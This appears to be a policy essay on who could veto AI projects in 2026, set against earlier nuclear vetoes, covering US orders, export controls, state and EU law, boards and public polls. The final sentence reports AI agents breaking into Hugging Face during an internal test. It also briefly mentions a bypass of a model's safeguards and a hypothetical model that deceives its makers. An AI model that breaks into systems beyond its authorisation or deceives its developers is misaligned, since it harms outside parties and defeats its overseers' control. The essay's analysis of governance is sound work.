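Blocking a project seldom removed the need it was meant to meet. Austria built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, close to the idle reactor, and coal smoke shortens lives even when a plant runs normally. Long Island went on burning oil and gas. Used fuel that might have gone to Yucca Mountain stayed in casks at power stations around the United States. Anyone deciding whether to refuse a project therefore needs to know what will probably replace it, which they may not learn from the builder's application alone.

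A good veto also comes early. Austria and Long Island refused finished reactors, after the builders had spent nearly all the money. Finland requires the town's answer before construction, and Cambridge intervened before Harvard had built its laboratory. Whoever holds the veto also needs independent advice. Swedish municipalities can pay for it from a fund that the nuclear companies finance, so they don't have to rely on SKB's experts. Because the Swedish override has strict conditions, it is a reasonable answer to the fear that every town will refuse something the country needs. The override of Nevada's veto could be used by any majority that wanted the waste to go somewhere else.

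The area a veto covers is the hardest thing to get right. A town can decide on a waste site whose leaks would stay underground nearby, but fallout from a reactor accident can cross several borders. Austrians had kept their own reactor shut for more than seven years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and the fallout contaminated Austria more heavily than most of Western Europe.

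## Who could stop private AI projects in 2026

A few American companies were building the most capable AI models in 2026, so most of the world was in a position like that of Austrians, who could vote on their own reactor but not on the one at Chernobyl. Some governments, courts and company boards could stop at least part of that work, and the American government did so twice in June.

### An order that disclaims licensing

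In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems. On 2 June President Trump responded with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It invited developers to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing the models with outside partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the order covered, using a secret test of their hacking ability.

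The order gave the government no power to refuse a model. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing AI. Under another, nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so an outsider could not use it to sue officials for overlooking a dangerous model. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the president could not lawfully have required licences anyway without a statute authorising them.

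The order also addressed only part of the danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes giving models human values, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that was good at deceiving its makers might never have qualified for review if it was bad at hacking.

Officials finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the rules cover only closed models, which people can use but not download, and do not clearly define which of these are advanced or dangerous enough to count. During a review, the company would have to store the model securely and limit which employees could use it. Leaving out open models is a weakness because they are the hardest to withdraw. It also means the rules do not affect the leading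 Chinese open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Stan (2026) complained in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules but most open-source developers had not. Outsiders had not seen the rules either, so they could not tell whether officials were following them.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

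Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and officials feared that attackers could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A White House official told Politico that the government had acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us".

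The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company promised in return to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

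If Anthropic was right about the danger, this was a wrongful refusal, but its customers got the models back within three weeks. The larger problem was that no company could have known the rule in advance. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear, public standards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

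The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the department also applied the rule to Canadians and Kenyans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether a company exports a model by answering questions over the internet, since the user never receives the model. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

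The order was an odd way to protect outsiders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The shutdown offered outsiders whatever protection it did only because Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable to attack a hospital in Nairobi, while the hospital's staff could not have used it to find their own weak points.

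The controls also left Anthropic free to train its next model, but they interfered with some work inside the company because its foreign employees lost access to the two new models. The department restored their access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

### A request with a threat behind it

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. Two White House offices asked it to stagger the release so that the government could test the model's security first, and OpenAI agreed. Quartz (2026) reports that the company began with 20 partners, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

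No statute let officials refuse GPT-5.6, but they had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's agreement was therefore voluntary in name only. When its author, Adam Conner, returned to the subject in the legal magazine Lawfare that October (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026), he still could not establish which models the unpublished rules covered, or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

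Conner is right that a threat can have the same effect as a licence requirement. But it is a poor substitute, because a licence applicant usually knows what it must prove and can challenge a refusal in court. Conner worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a competitor of a company the president's family had invested in. He does not claim that either has happened.

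He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Under the proposal in the Atlantic Council article, officials would have to find "broad, ongoing harm" in writing before suspending a widely used model, and the order would expire after 30 days without new evidence. These rules would make abuse harder, but a requirement to show ongoing harm is a bad fit for a catastrophic hazard because the public needs to act before the harm begins.

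Both proposals mainly concern models that companies have released or are about to release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, would also make companies disclose sufficiently powerful systems at any stage of development. That would close an important gap, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it.

### When the builder refused

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to veto what the government might do with its AI, which is the reverse of outsiders vetoing a builder's project. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any limits and designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

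The US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

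The Commerce Department complained that Anthropic did not control tightly enough what people did with its models, while the Pentagon complained that the company had too much control. Both departments wanted the government to make the final decision, which is what Thompson and Torenberg recommend.

Anthropic's limits might have helped some outsiders, such as people who have no contract with the army but whom an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake. But these people did not ask Anthropic to speak for them, and the company chose which of their interests to defend. Its limit on surveillance covered only Americans, so it would not have stopped the army from reading the nurse's messages. The refusal also had little effect on what the army could buy, because OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

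### Congress and the states

Congress could require a licence to train a model as well as to sell one, but it had not done so by early December. In November voters gave the Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. These audits would cover development, but they would not necessarily let anyone stop it.

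Trump could veto any such law. Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The strongest veto in American AI policy for the next two years may therefore be the president's, which would protect the companies building AI.

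In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from training the largest models unless they could shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law follows California's approach. Officials in both states can punish a company for hiding a danger, but these laws do not let them block a model because it is dangerous.

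Even these laws may not last. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a draft federal bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado AI law. Trahan's bill would override only weaker state laws.

### What Brussels can withdraw

The European Union has the clearest legal veto over finished models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover if it disobeys. These powers were due to take effect in August 2026. They apply to models on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale.

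A company could therefore keep training a model in California even if the Commission barred it from Europe. The company might still change the model for everyone, because Europe has about 450 million customers and a separate version costs money. The nurse would then benefit from a European decision, as people outside Europe sometimes benefit from its rules on chemicals, but she would be no safer if the company just left Europe.

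The Commission also depends on developers to tell it what has gone wrong. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving their most powerful models, but its definition of a serious incident covers only AI systems, meaning the finished products that contain a model. A developer might therefore argue that it need not report an accident in its own laboratory.

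Anthropic's Mythos model shows how much the Commission relied on cooperation before its new powers began. Anthropic announced the model in April, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had an agreement to get access. Eleven days later, Anthropic switched off the new version because the US government had ordered it to cut off foreigners' access. Some European lawmakers called this an American "kill switch".

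### Refusing the building

A town can sometimes refuse the data centre that would train an AI model, even if it cannot refuse the model itself. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of a huge data centre called Project Blue, which would have used the city's water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and redesigned the cooling to use much less water. Residents had complained mostly about water and electricity, so the council got them part of what they wanted.

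The refusal had nothing to do with what anyone would train in the building. As with Suffolk County's veto of the Shoreham reactor, local officials have to use a power meant for another purpose. The veto is also much weaker against AI. Keeping a reactor on Long Island from opening protects Long Islanders from it, but a model that would have been trained in Arizona could harm Arizonans just as easily if a company trained it in Texas.

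Senator Sanders's proposed national halt to data centre construction would make it harder for companies to relocate. It would directly affect AI development by slowing the growth of computing power. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and the halt would also hold up computing for hospitals and banks. It would be a blunt way to stop a few dangerous models, but easy to enforce because nobody can hide a construction site that large.

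### The people who could simply stop

A company's board can cancel a training run, delay a release or refuse a customer without asking anyone. No government had such broad power over AI in 2026. But boards have found this power hard to use against the people who run the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, whose legal duty was to a charity's mission and not to investors, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The directors could not run the company without them, and Altman was back within five days.

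Anthropic tried another design, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the public good. Under the law of Delaware, where it is registered, only shareholders can sue the directors for getting that balance wrong. The nurse is part of the public that the company promises to benefit, but she cannot enforce that promise.

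### A public that wants to wait

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised, calls for more than any of these bodies has attempted. It would delay development, as well as sale, until scientists and the public were satisfied. Builders would have to persuade both groups, since the project would stay on hold if the public were undecided. The statement has no legal force and does not specify how to measure public support.

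Polls give some idea of the answer. In autumn 2025 the institute, which campaigns for the ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who would accept a safe superintelligence and people who would never accept one. Even so, it is well over twice the quarter of votes that would be enough to force a reduction under Weitzman's proposed voting rule for climate engineering.

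In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two AI policies. Eighty percent chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent chose to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. The question did not mention China or the harm from delaying a cure, either of which might have changed some answers. It also combined safety with data security, so a person worried only about stolen passwords would have chosen to keep the rules.

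Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The subject mattered to these voters, but they could include people who wanted a data centre as well as people who feared one. All three polls covered only Americans.

### A slowdown that became an accord

In September 2026 AI executive Dario Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in advanced AI. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that fellow executives Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) also reports Amodei's call, and adds that he and Altman had pushed for government guardrails. A government rule covering every company would have answered the companies' usual objection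 to pausing alone.

Trump said that the United States could not let China take the lead, and on 29 September he invited AI companies to the White House to sign an accord. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team test the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to test it again, and report the results to an independent committee of its board. Unlike the government's actions in June, the accord covers training as well as release, and biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking.

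But the accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standard they will apply, and it does not require a company to stop if an auditor finds something alarming. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier for outsiders to notice if a company does nothing, but outsiders could only complain about it.

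The accord was also a missed opportunity. Its signatories included most of the leading American developers, and a pause agreed among them could have slowed frontier AI development without a new law, at least until Chinese companies caught up. They agreed to check their work more carefully but did not address slowing it down.

### Who answers to the people at risk

| Who could say no? | To the release of a model? | To its training? | Who can replace or overrule them? |
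|---|---|---|---|
| The president and his departments | Yes in practice, on doubtful legal grounds | No clear power | American voters, Congress and the courts |
| Congress | Yes, by passing a law | Yes, by passing a law | American voters, and the president's veto |
| California and New York | Not under their current AI laws | Not under their current AI laws | Their own voters, and Congress |
| The European Commission | Yes, in Europe | No | Europe's governments, parliament and courts |
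| Town councils | No | Only by refusing a site | Local residents, and sometimes the state |
| Company boards | Yes | Yes | Mostly shareholders, and in practice the staff |

Congress and the boards have the clearest power to stop development. Congress answers only to American voters, a small fraction of the people a worldwide disaster could kill, and the boards answer to even fewer people. Kenya's government, the only one the nurse can vote for, could try to keep a model out of Kenya but could not prevent anyone from building it.

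The officials who used their power in 2026 used it against finished models, mainly because of hacking. Such action would not have prevented the year's most alarming accident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which nobody had asked the government for permission to run.
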